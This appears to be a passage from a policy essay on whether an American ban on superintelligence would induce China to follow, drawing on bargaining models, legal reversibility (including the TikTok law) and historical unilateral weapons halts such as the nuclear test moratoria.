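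However, a pause in this model is much milder than a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would leave a country no chance of winning. A paused country stays in the contest, and in the example the United States would still finish first about two times out of three. The leader can pause because it expects to win anyway, so the model supports a temporary pause while the lead is large, but not a permanent ban.

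Roussel and colleagues think conditions for a halt are improving because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Nearly all their evidence comes from Western experts, polls and governments, so it is better evidence of how American voters see the risk than of how Chinese leaders do. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

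### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that each country can see what the other is doing. If *q* is 20% and China suspects that the United States has moved its work to a secret laboratory, China should still stop unless it puts the probability of a secret project above about 56%. At *q* = 12%, a probability of 19% would be enough to make it race. The closer China's estimate is to the threshold, the more convincing the ban has to be.

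It is unclear how well either country can see the other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors under which states would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. If the United States could still do this after a ban, racing alone would be worth less to China. But a 50% chance of sabotage would only halve China's gain at *q* = 5%, from 0.50 to 0.25. To make China stop, racing would also have to harm it in some way, such as through lost trade or a risk of war.

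The model also has only one round, but China would not have to reply on the day the ban took effect. It could keep developing AI until it was close to superintelligence, learn more about the danger, and then decide whether to stop. The United States would bear the ban's disadvantages for years without knowing whether it had worked. Waiting would hurt the United States under a conditional law too, because American companies would go on racing while the two governments negotiated. Each percentage point that this added to the risk of catastrophe would lower the United States' payoff by 0.09.

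According to Roussel and colleagues, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes account of the returns that countries earn from progress before anyone reaches the goal. If these returns were worth 0.5 to China however the race ended, it would race alone at any *q* below 15%. China could earn most of them without building superintelligence, so a Chinese government that feared the last step might copy a ban on superintelligence alone but reject one that also covered today's advanced systems.

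Whether China would follow an American ban also depends on other countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually allow development on widely available hardware. If a third country might race after the United States and China stopped, a joint halt would be worth less than 0 to both of them. China would then have less reason to follow the ban, unless the two countries could work together to stop the others.

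The model has no payoff for a preventive attack by the rival, and including one would strengthen the case for the ban. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that a rival which saw American AI as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action, and that the United States could make itself safer by showing restraint. If a race carried even a small risk of war between nuclear powers, the United States would gain something from stopping before China had replied.

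The most important simplification is that both countries share one estimate of *q*. In practice, the United States would use its own estimate to decide on a ban, and China would use its own to decide how to respond.

### How dangerous China thinks superintelligence is

Chinese officials have acknowledged the risk in general terms. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a speech, though it concedes that this is hard for a layperson to interpret. In November 2023, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The position China took in Shenzhen on human control of AI is consistent with this.

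These statements show that the subject is respectable in Beijing, but not whether Chinese leaders put *q* at 5% or 20%, since an official with either estimate could have made them.

China's support for international rules is even weaker evidence. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance", according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A government would take China's position if it feared AI, but also if it was behind and wanted rules to restrain the leader.

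Chinese researchers have also raised the issue. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, warns that the fragmentation of the world's technology raises the risk of more intense competition in AI and of a loss of control over technological development. "Loss of control" could mean that AI systems escape their developers or only that governments fail to manage the technology. The commentary recommends measures to build confidence between the two countries. This suggests that its author sees mistrust as a large part of the problem, which would fit a stag hunt.

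China's actions may be more informative than its officials' statements. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors created almost all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the United States acts as though a race is under way. A ban would clearly signal that no race is under way.

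This evidence has two possible explanations. Chinese leaders may hold back because they think superintelligence is dangerous, in which case they would probably welcome an American ban and might follow suit. Or they may not believe that superintelligence is close. They would then have no strong view about *q*, and an American ban might persuade them to take the prospect seriously. They could conclude either that superintelligence was too dangerous to build or that the United States had left them a valuable prize.

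Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite this as an example that critics of a moratorium use. Wu's plans don't show what the Communist Party would do, since the Party can stop a Chinese company more easily than Congress can stop an American one. But if the Chinese government let Alibaba continue after an American ban, that would be a strong sign that the government did not intend to follow.

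If China did stop, it could build on controls it already has. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* says the government already reviews AI models before release to control what they generate, and could easily adapt the system to restrict models for safety reasons. But reviewing models before release would not stop a company from training a dangerous one and using it internally. To match an American ban on development, China would have to control training as well.

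## How firmly a statute binds the state that passed it

China's response to an American ban would depend partly on how long Chinese leaders expected the ban to last. A ban could be easy or hard to reverse both legally and practically. Legal reversibility is how easily Congress or the president could repeal, suspend or ignore the law. Practical reversibility is how quickly the halted work could resume once the law no longer prevented it. A ban could be easy to reverse in one sense and hard in the other. Congress might repeal it within weeks and find that the laboratories had emptied, or keep it for decades while every chip and researcher stayed in place.

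### The reversibility dilemma

A ban that is easy to undo gives China little assurance, because American companies could resume the banned work after the next election. Making the ban hard to undo gives China much more assurance but leaves the president with nothing to trade. In the earlier invented example, China would accept inspections in return for a treaty only if it thought the ban had more than a 40% chance of failing.

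This dilemma looks less severe once the two kinds of reversibility are separated. They can combine in four ways:

| | Work could resume quickly | Work could resume only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Law easy to undo | A one-year pause on large training runs, with laboratories and data centers intact | A pause that the president can lift by order, after companies have dismantled their chips and let their research teams go |
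| Law hard to undo | A permanent criminal ban, while the same chips go on serving customers with permitted AI | A permanent ban, with the chips dismantled and no factory making replacements |

The one-year pause leaves the president almost everything to offer in negotiations, but China can rely on it for only a year. The permanent ban with dismantled chips reassures China most, but leaves the president the least to offer. If the law is easy to lift but the chips have been dismantled, the United States has already given up most of what it would lose under a permanent halt, and China can see that from the dismantling without relying on the statute.

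A permanent ban that leaves the laboratories intact still gives a negotiator something to offer. Suppose that Congress would need three months to repeal the ban and the companies one more month to restart. China would then have four months' notice of a new American programme, and would probably want to keep its own ready. If dismantling the chips stretched the restart to 18 months, China would have 21 months' notice and could shut its own programme down with less risk. The president could offer those 17 extra months in exchange for inspections, even though the ban was already law.

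Congress could therefore stop the work by statute and leave the equipment intact for negotiators to bargain with. But intact laboratories make secret work easier, so the ban would protect people less in the meantime. The equipment would also lose its bargaining value, because after several years the chips would be old and China would concede little to see them destroyed. Researchers would keep their knowledge even if the equipment were dismantled, so even the slowest restart would be much faster than the original work.

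### The price of backing down

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) studied two bargainers dividing a cake. Each announces the share it wants and can later accept less, but incurs a revocation cost if it does. Muthoo showed that a bargainer's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking, which is the extra penalty for each further slice it gives up.

If the two demands add up to more than the whole cake, Muthoo's model settles the matter with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The gains count after subtracting any penalties for backing down. Suppose that side A pays a penalty of *k*A for each unit it concedes, and side B pays *k*B. Conceding a unit then costs A 1 + *k*A in total, because it loses the unit and pays the penalty as well. Neither side can profitably ask for more once their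 demands stand in the same ratio as these total costs, so A receives

(1 + *k*A) / (2 + *k*A + *k*B).

If *k*A is 3 and *k*B is 1, A loses 4 by conceding one unit, while B loses only 2. A therefore gets 4/6 of the cake, or two thirds. If B then raises its penalty to 3, they go back to half each.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reached a similar result with a cruder procedure. After incompatible demands, each side can only stick to its own demand or accept what the other has offered, and if both stick they get nothing. This gives a range of possible outcomes instead of a single one. With the same linear penalties, A's share lies between *k*A / (1 + *k*A + *k*B) and (1 + *k*A) / (1 + *k*A + *k*B):

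| A's penalty | B's penalty | A's share, Muthoo | A's share, Dutta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33–67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 60–80% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 43–57% |
| 9 | 1 | 83% | 82–91% |

Dutta also explains why a side with a high penalty can't demand everything. The penalty grows with the distance between what a side asked for and what it accepts, so a greedy demand increases the opponent's penalty for giving in and makes the opponent firmer. If Washington demanded that China dismantle its whole AI industry, a Chinese leader who had publicly promised to protect it would lose more by yielding than if Washington had asked for inspections.

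In these models the penalty falls on a bargainer who accepts less than he asked for. A law that forbade the president to sign a weak treaty would work this way, because he would have to go back to Congress before conceding. A domestic ban leaves the president as free to concede as before, so his *k* is still zero, and Muthoo's formula gives no reason to expect him to win a larger share.

### When both sides are bound

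In Muthoo's model, the bargainers always reach a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, explain that this is typical of models in which everybody knows the revocation costs and there is no randomness. Commitment in these models affects how the gains from a deal are divided but doesn't waste any of them.

In economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, by contrast, the bargainers don't know in advance how firmly their commitments will hold. As Dutta describes it, each side makes its demand, then discovers how much it would lose by backing down. Both may gamble on a tough demand, each hoping to be stuck with it while the other side can still back down. If both are stuck, there is no deal. Ellingsen and Miettinen took up the same problem in 2008 and assumed that a side loses something just by trying to commit.

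A simplified example shows why the gamble is tempting. Two sides divide 100. Each can try to commit to taking everything, and an attempt works 60% of the time. If exactly one side is committed, the other gives in. If neither is, they split the 100 evenly.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | 50 | 50 |
| Only A tries | 80 | 20 |
| Both try | 32 | 32 |

If both sides try to commit, there is a 36% chance that both succeed and the whole 100 is lost. A still does better by trying, whatever B does. On average, A gets 80 rather than 50 if B doesn't try, and 32 rather than 20 if B does. A fee below 12 for trying would not change this. More reliable commitments would leave both sides worse off. If attempts worked 90% of the time, the two sides would deadlock in 81% of cases and each could expect 9.5 instead of 32.

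Something similar could happen if Congress ordered the president to accept nothing less than a full ban while the Chinese leadership vowed never to admit inspectors. Neither government would know how well its own position would hold, because majorities in Congress change and party leaders sometimes quietly drop a slogan. A domestic ban does not carry this particular risk because it does not require China to agree to anything.

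Deadlock may not require uncertainty. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, a game-theoretic study of states close to conflict, finds that war becomes a possible outcome when both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if each knows everything about the other. Its results give a reason to negotiate in secret. Congress can't do that with a statute, because statutes are public.

Weak commitments can matter too. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models bargainers whose attempts to commit nearly always fail. They still try, ask for slightly incompatible terms, and almost always compromise. Their division of the gains depends on whose attempt was more likely to hold, even when both probabilities are tiny. A law that China expected the president to ignore nine times out of ten might therefore shift the terms a little, provided China's own declarations were even less likely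 to hold.

Tatur's motivating case is the Greek debt crisis of 2015. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, ruled out any retreat on pensions and labour law. In July he accepted pension cuts and a freer labour market in return for €86 billion. Tatur suggests that Tsipras may have expected his "red lines" to move the starting point of the later talks. Perhaps they did, but the final terms crossed almost all of them. If Greece is a good model for AI talks, announcements alone would probably achieve very little.

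Laboratory experiments give some support to these theories. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested a model in which a few obstinate bargainers stick to their demands and everyone else has a reason to imitate them. When the experimenters introduced obstinate bargainers, the subjects imitated them. A government whose rival claims to have no room for manoeuvre faces the same difficulty as those subjects' opponents, because it can't tell whether the rival is unable to move or only pretending.

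Chlaß and Miettinen gave pairs of people €12 to divide. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. After a refusal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a visible, unbreakable commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. Responders asked for about half or slightly more, although a selfish responder should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer with the same €2 he would get after a refusal. When both could commit at the same time, both again chose positions near an equal split, and in the later rounds almost no money was lost.

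So people who could bind themselves perfectly neither took everything nor ended in deadlock. The researchers think reciprocity and a wish for equal opportunity explain this best. Their subjects also had an obvious fair split to aim for, whereas the United States and China disagree about whether fairness in AI means setting equal ceilings or keeping the present ranking.

Chlaß and Miettinen describe another 2024 experiment that is closer to the choice a legislature faces. In it, Chen and colleagues let responders choose how much it would cost them to abandon their minimum demand. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the demand credible, but many responders chose a cost low enough that they could still profit from backing down. Legislators do much the same when they pass a tough law but give the president a way around it.

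### How an American ban could come undone

No Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws, but repeal is difficult. It takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Without the signature, it takes two thirds of both houses. If Congress had enacted a ban over Trump's veto, two thirds of each house would already have voted for it, and a repeal would need many of those legislators to change sides or lose their seats. Congress might suspend the ban quietly by adding a provision to a large spending bill that nobody wants to block. But China would have good reason to expect a permanent ban to remain law for years.

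An expiry date takes that advantage away, because supporters of the ban would have to win a new vote to renew it, and the president could end it by vetoing the renewal. China would treat a three-year ban as a promise for three years at most, and might wait to see whether it was renewed.

Congress often lets the president waive a law for reasons of national security. The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 called for the American embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by 1999, but it let the president postpone the move for six months at a time. Presidents of both parties did so for nearly two decades, and the embassy opened there only in 2018. A similar waiver in an AI ban would allow a president to threaten to let companies resume the banned work if China refused inspections, and he would not need Congress to carry out the threat. The waiver would also weaken the promise to keep the ban, because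 a president who wanted to race could use it whatever China did.

An administration can also read a law narrowly. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to end military hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In their paper on reassuring rivals about American AI, Patell and Guest note that the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". In 2018 it argued that its strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Government lawyers could read the vaguer phrases in the Sanders–Casar bill just as narrowly.

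Government projects raise a further problem, because most legislators might never hear of them. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive work as special access programs. Patell and Guest explain that the defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some of them, so only the heads of the relevant committees and a few staff receive the information. They suggest forbidding such waivers for weapons derived from AI. A ban on superintelligence would need the same rule to convince Chinese officials who suspected a secret laboratory.

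The simplest way for a president to escape a ban is to leave it unenforced. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. Congress can let private citizens sue instead, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own, and the danger of superintelligence is the same for everybody.

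Companies might still hesitate, because the government would also have trouble committing not to enforce the statute. It usually has five years to bring federal criminal charges, so the next administration could prosecute work that this one had tolerated. A president can pardon crimes already committed but not future ones, so an executive facing up to 20 years in prison would have to trust that the pardon would come.

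### The TikTok law

Even a firm statute can do little to bind a president, as Congress found when it tried to force the sale of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Senate passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 by 79 votes to 18, and President Biden signed it. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would owe up to $5,000 for each user, which for about 170 million American users could in theory have reached $850 billion.

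On paper, the president had little discretion. He could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was significant progress towards a sale, including binding legal agreements. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok v. Garland*. TikTok stopped working for American users the following night.

TikTok was back within a day, after Trump promised relief. On 20 January, hours after taking office, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He made no certification. Three more orders, in April, June and September, pushed enforcement back to mid-December. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the companies in writing that they had incurred no liability and that the government was giving up its claims against them.

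The delays coincided with trade talks with China, and the sale became part of them. Beijing's approval mattered because Chinese export rules covered TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In March Trump said he might cut tariffs a little to get a deal. In April he said that China had backed away from an agreement because of his new tariffs, and would approve it in 15 minutes if he lowered them. Congress had passed the Act to remove the app from Chinese control, but the Chinese government could now ask for something in return for approving the sale.

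American and Chinese negotiators announced a framework in Madrid in September 2025. Trump then declared by order that the planned sale met the Act's requirements, and delayed enforcement for another 120 days. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% threshold for foreign control under the Act. It also licensed its algorithm to the new company, although the Act bars cooperation on recommendation algorithms. Some legislators questioned whether the deal complied.

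The Act did have some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until 13 February 2025, more than three weeks after Trump told his officials not to enforce the law, and restored it only after the government gave them assurances. ByteDance also eventually gave up majority ownership, after long refusing to. The threat that a later administration would collect the penalties probably helped, so the statute was more effective than an ordinary presidential demand.

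A year of non-enforcement would do much more damage to a ban on superintelligence, though. The government could have shut TikTok down in December 2025 with roughly the same result as in January. If companies spent the year training banned AI systems, the systems would exist before anyone enforced the law. A Chinese official who remembered TikTok would consider the president's opinion of a ban as well as its text and the size of the majority behind it. If the president described AI as a race he was winning, the official might give the ban little weight until he left office.

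### Costs that survive a change of government

A state's intentions can change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A signal that accurately shows what today's government wants may give no information about what the next one will want. If a ban passed in 2027, a new president would be responsible for it by January 2029.

A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. In a formal model of this power-shift problem, an aggressive state keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating its rivals. A penalty of 5 is enough if that gain is 3, but not if it is 50.

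Patell and Guest study a different promise from a domestic ban. They assume that the United States may acquire powerful AI and ask how it could convince other countries that it would not use it to threaten their survival. A ban is a promise not to build such AI at all. Their classification of costs is still useful, and it applies to a ban roughly as follows:

| Type of cost | When the state pays it | Example under a ban |
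|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Voters punish a president who abandons the ban |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Companies write off unfinished training runs |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The government pays for inspectors every year |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | The country places chips abroad and loses them if it resumes the work |

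In their setting, sunk and installment costs prove nothing about a state's intentions. A state that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would accept them too, because it would gain even more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive attack while its AI was unfinished. This conclusion only partly applies to a ban. An aggressive state can hold extra summits or pay for inspectors and still build its AI, but if it really halts the work, it delays what it wants. A halt that China can see is therefore better evidence of intentions than most sunk costs, unless the aggressive state has a secret project or expects to resume soon.

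The power-shift problem is milder for the same reason. While the ban holds, no American superintelligence exists to make the penalties look small. But the closer the technology comes, the more a president or company could gain by breaking the ban, while the prison terms and fines would stay at their 2027 levels.

Tying hands depends on somebody punishing the leader who breaks a promise, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit. They cite one piece of contrary evidence, a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances as well as threats credible. But respondents in a survey experiment have no stake in the outcome, and voters who had just heard that American AI was about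 to overtake every rival might be more forgiving.

A ban has one advantage over the promises that Patell and Guest consider, because its supporters want it for their own safety. They would have a reason to punish a president who dropped it even if they didn't care about promises made to China. The more a Chinese official believed that American voters feared superintelligence, the less he would worry about repeal.

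Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals. Their main example is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. The United States could put many AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and American companies would keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

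Such an arrangement would make a state's domestic ban harder to reverse in practice while keeping the chips in use. Companies could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, but could not count on having them if Congress repealed the ban. The arrangement would also give the president something to offer after the ban passed, because he could agree to move chips abroad in stages as China admitted inspectors.

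Patell and Guest warn that if the chips were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and break its promise, so they prefer an arrangement with no end date. They also warn that a deposit large enough to deter a powerful state may be too large for its voters to accept. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Another risk they raise is that a state with powerful AI might take its chips back by force, although it would have to do so before the host could destroy them.

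They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. A less demanding version might put only part of the country's chips abroad, enough to delay a restart by several months. Even then, the host would have to know what the chips were computing and whether Americans had secretly built another data center at home.

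## What followed when states stopped first

Several governments have halted work on a weapon before a rival agreed to do the same. Most of these halts concerned nuclear tests, which a state needs to be confident that a new warhead design works. Like a ban on superintelligence, a test halt stops a state from improving a technology but lets it keep what it already has.

### The nuclear test halt of 1958–61

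On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to follow. Its legislature decreed the halt, but the government could resume testing if the other two continued. The Soviet Union had completed a large series of tests days earlier, and the United States was about to begin one.

The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Dwight Eisenhower first agreed to a conference of scientific experts, who concluded in August that a system for detecting tests was feasible. He then offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began, if the Soviet Union did the same. All three countries tested that autumn, so the Soviet halt had already ended when the mutual one started in early November.

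Eisenhower's suspension of nuclear tests was backed only by his word. Time reported that in 1959 he extended it by two months, although the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected that it was holding back research on compact weapons. He let the formal pledge expire that December. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the United States free to test again but promised to announce any resumption in advance.

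The Soviet Union ended the halt by announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, citing French tests and the Berlin crisis. It exploded the first device on 1 September, having evidently prepared while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. On 30 October it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but the United States did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Both countries had been free to resume, but the Soviet Union gained several months by choosing the date.

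CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. The treaty that followed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would require, and it provided for no inspectors. The moratorium may have helped by starting the talks, but the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout explain the treaty at least as well, and both governments could replace the tests they gave up by testing underground.

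### Nixon and biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and limited American research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did this through a speech and a presidential directive, and asked nothing of the Soviet Union in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. A later president could have reversed the policy until the United States ratified a treaty in 1975, but by then the government had destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities.

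The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study of unilateral steps written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that American diplomats saw signs in August 1970 that this position was changing. In 1971 Moscow submitted a draft on biological weapons alone, and that August the American and Soviet governments released identical texts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspections. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

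The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

Critics of a domestic AI ban fear this outcome, in which the United States stops, its rival carries on in secret and nobody has the right to inspect. But the United States would probably not have won inspections by keeping its biological weapons. The Soviet Union was also refusing inspectors for nuclear tests, even though the United States was still conducting its own. The British draft treaty, which predates Nixon's announcement, provided only for investigating complaints. The two superpowers then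 weakened it together, and Bidgood and Revill suggest that they were using the talks to prepare for nuclear negotiations that mattered more to them. In 2001, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States rejected a proposed system of inspections for the convention.

The comparison with chemical weapons points the other way. Nixon kept the American chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspections. But by then Moscow had accepted inspectors in other treaties too, so the change in Soviet policy may explain the difference.

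The rival explanation for Nixon's decision is that he gave up weapons he hardly wanted. His science advisers had found biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* adds that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap counter to that arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale, and the renunciation may have been intended to mislead other countries into thinking they were not worth having. If so, the United States could gain from stopping even if Moscow never followed.

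Nixon's government also tried to prove that it had stopped. The press widely reported the destruction of the stocks, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted facility. But Bidgood and Revill cite a later interview with a senior Russian scholar, who said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever proof the United States offered. An American AI ban would face the same difficulty if Chinese officials assumed the real work had moved to a secret laboratory.

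### The Soviet moratorium of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March, told President Ronald Reagan in a letter on 28 July 1985 that he would stop nuclear tests. The halt was to run from 6 August to the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. It was a political declaration that Gorbachev could drop at any time, but he renewed it repeatedly. It lasted 19 months, during which the United States conducted more than 20 tests.

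Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal. The United States was still modernizing its nuclear forces, while the Soviet Union had largely finished. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had completed their tests and that a mutual halt would leave the United States unable to catch up. Some officials thought the offer was aimed at his plan for missile defences in space. Others remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev also announced the halt publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. American government analysts likewise judged that his August 1986 extension was addressed mainly to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS, 1986).

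In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating, provided the United States joined his halt to nuclear testing, Time reported. Soviet governments had refused to open sensitive military sites for 25 years. Gorbachev had stopped testing without asking for anything first, and was now adding a concession to get the United States to stop too. The Reagan administration still refused. When he extended the halt again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

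The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, after another American test. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) attributes the resumption to pressure from the Soviet military and notes that the halt had a substantial effect on Western public opinion.

American and Soviet experts held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and formal negotiations followed. In 1988 each side visited the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions entered into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with helping to revive the subject. But relations were already improving for other reasons, and the treaties allowed both countries to keep testing.

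### Congress and anti-satellite weapons

While Reagan was refusing to stop nuclear tests, Congress barred him from testing anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union had last tested its satellite interceptor in 1982. In August 1983 it promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space as long as other countries held back. On 13 September 1985 the US Air Force destroyed an old American satellite with a missile fired from an F-15 fighter.

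In that December's defence budget, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on testing the missile against an object in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out such a test after 3 October 1985. The ban lasted only one fiscal year at a time, so its supporters needed a new vote each year to renew it, which they won twice. In 1986 the Air Force kept to the ban's wording by aiming two test missiles at the infrared light of stars.

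The Soviet Union did not test its interceptor again, and the Pentagon cancelled the American missile in 1988. The law therefore worked as a conditional restraint, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union, which had already stopped testing. Both countries may also have cared little about the weapons, since the Soviet interceptor could reach only satellites in low orbits and the American missile was behind schedule and over budget. No treaty followed, and China destroyed a satellite in 2007, the United States in 2008 and Russia in 2021.

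In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration tried again, promising in a statement not to conduct destructive tests with missiles launched from the ground. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in a resolution that December, though Russia and China voted against it. In 2025 Italy proposed that states consider making the commitment legally binding.

### The exchange of 1991

President George H. W. Bush obtained the fastest response to a unilateral step. On 27 September 1991 he announced on television that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land, remove them from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union followed, and invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a matching list that included a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

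Bush acted mainly because he feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads as it broke up. He got many of them moved to central storage within a few years by going first, and long negotiations might have finished too late. But the two sides never turned the cuts in short-range weapons into a treaty, and Russia did not do everything Bush had asked.

Bidgood and Revill compare this success with Gorbachev's failure in 1985. By 1991, both countries had finished modernizing their forces and wanted to save money, and their leaders trusted each other more. Bush briefed Gorbachev and telephoned him before announcing anything publicly. Some of Bush's own officials also wanted to be rid of weapons he was giving up. The Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and his national security adviser called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program".

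The Soviet Union also gave up little by halting its nuclear tests. Public anger in Kazakhstan had already closed its main test site, and it had conducted only one recent test at its remaining site in the Arctic, in October 1990. The halt still influenced the US Congress.

### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment

After Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet halt and asked the United States to reciprocate, members of both parties in Congress introduced bills to stop American tests for a year. On 4 June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a halt that would end if any former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that tracks congressional votes. On 3 August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a longer measure sponsored by Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican, James Exon, a moderate Democrat, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader.

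Bush opposed the test halt and could have vetoed it as a separate bill, since its House majority was well short of the two thirds needed to override him. But the sponsors had attached it to the annual budget for energy and water projects, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas that he supported. He signed the budget, including the test halt, on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election.

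The amendment is section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992). It divides the future into three periods:

| Period | Rule for American nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1992 to 30 June 1993 | None |
| 1 July 1993 to 30 September 1996 | At most 15, with no more than five in any reporting period |
| After 30 September 1996 | None, unless a foreign state tests after that date |

Tests in the middle period had to serve narrow purposes. Most were limited to checking warheads fitted with modern safety features, such as explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident. One test per reporting period could check a weapon's reliability if the president certified that this was vital to national security. Britain could also conduct one test. The president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could block the tests by joint resolution. This check was weaker than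 it looks because the president could veto the resolution.

Each report had to include a schedule for resuming talks with Russia on testing and a plan for a multilateral ban by 30 September 1996. Congress therefore combined a halt with a deadline and an instruction to negotiate. It also allowed the United States to test for three and a quarter years from July 1993, so the president had something to give up in the talks.

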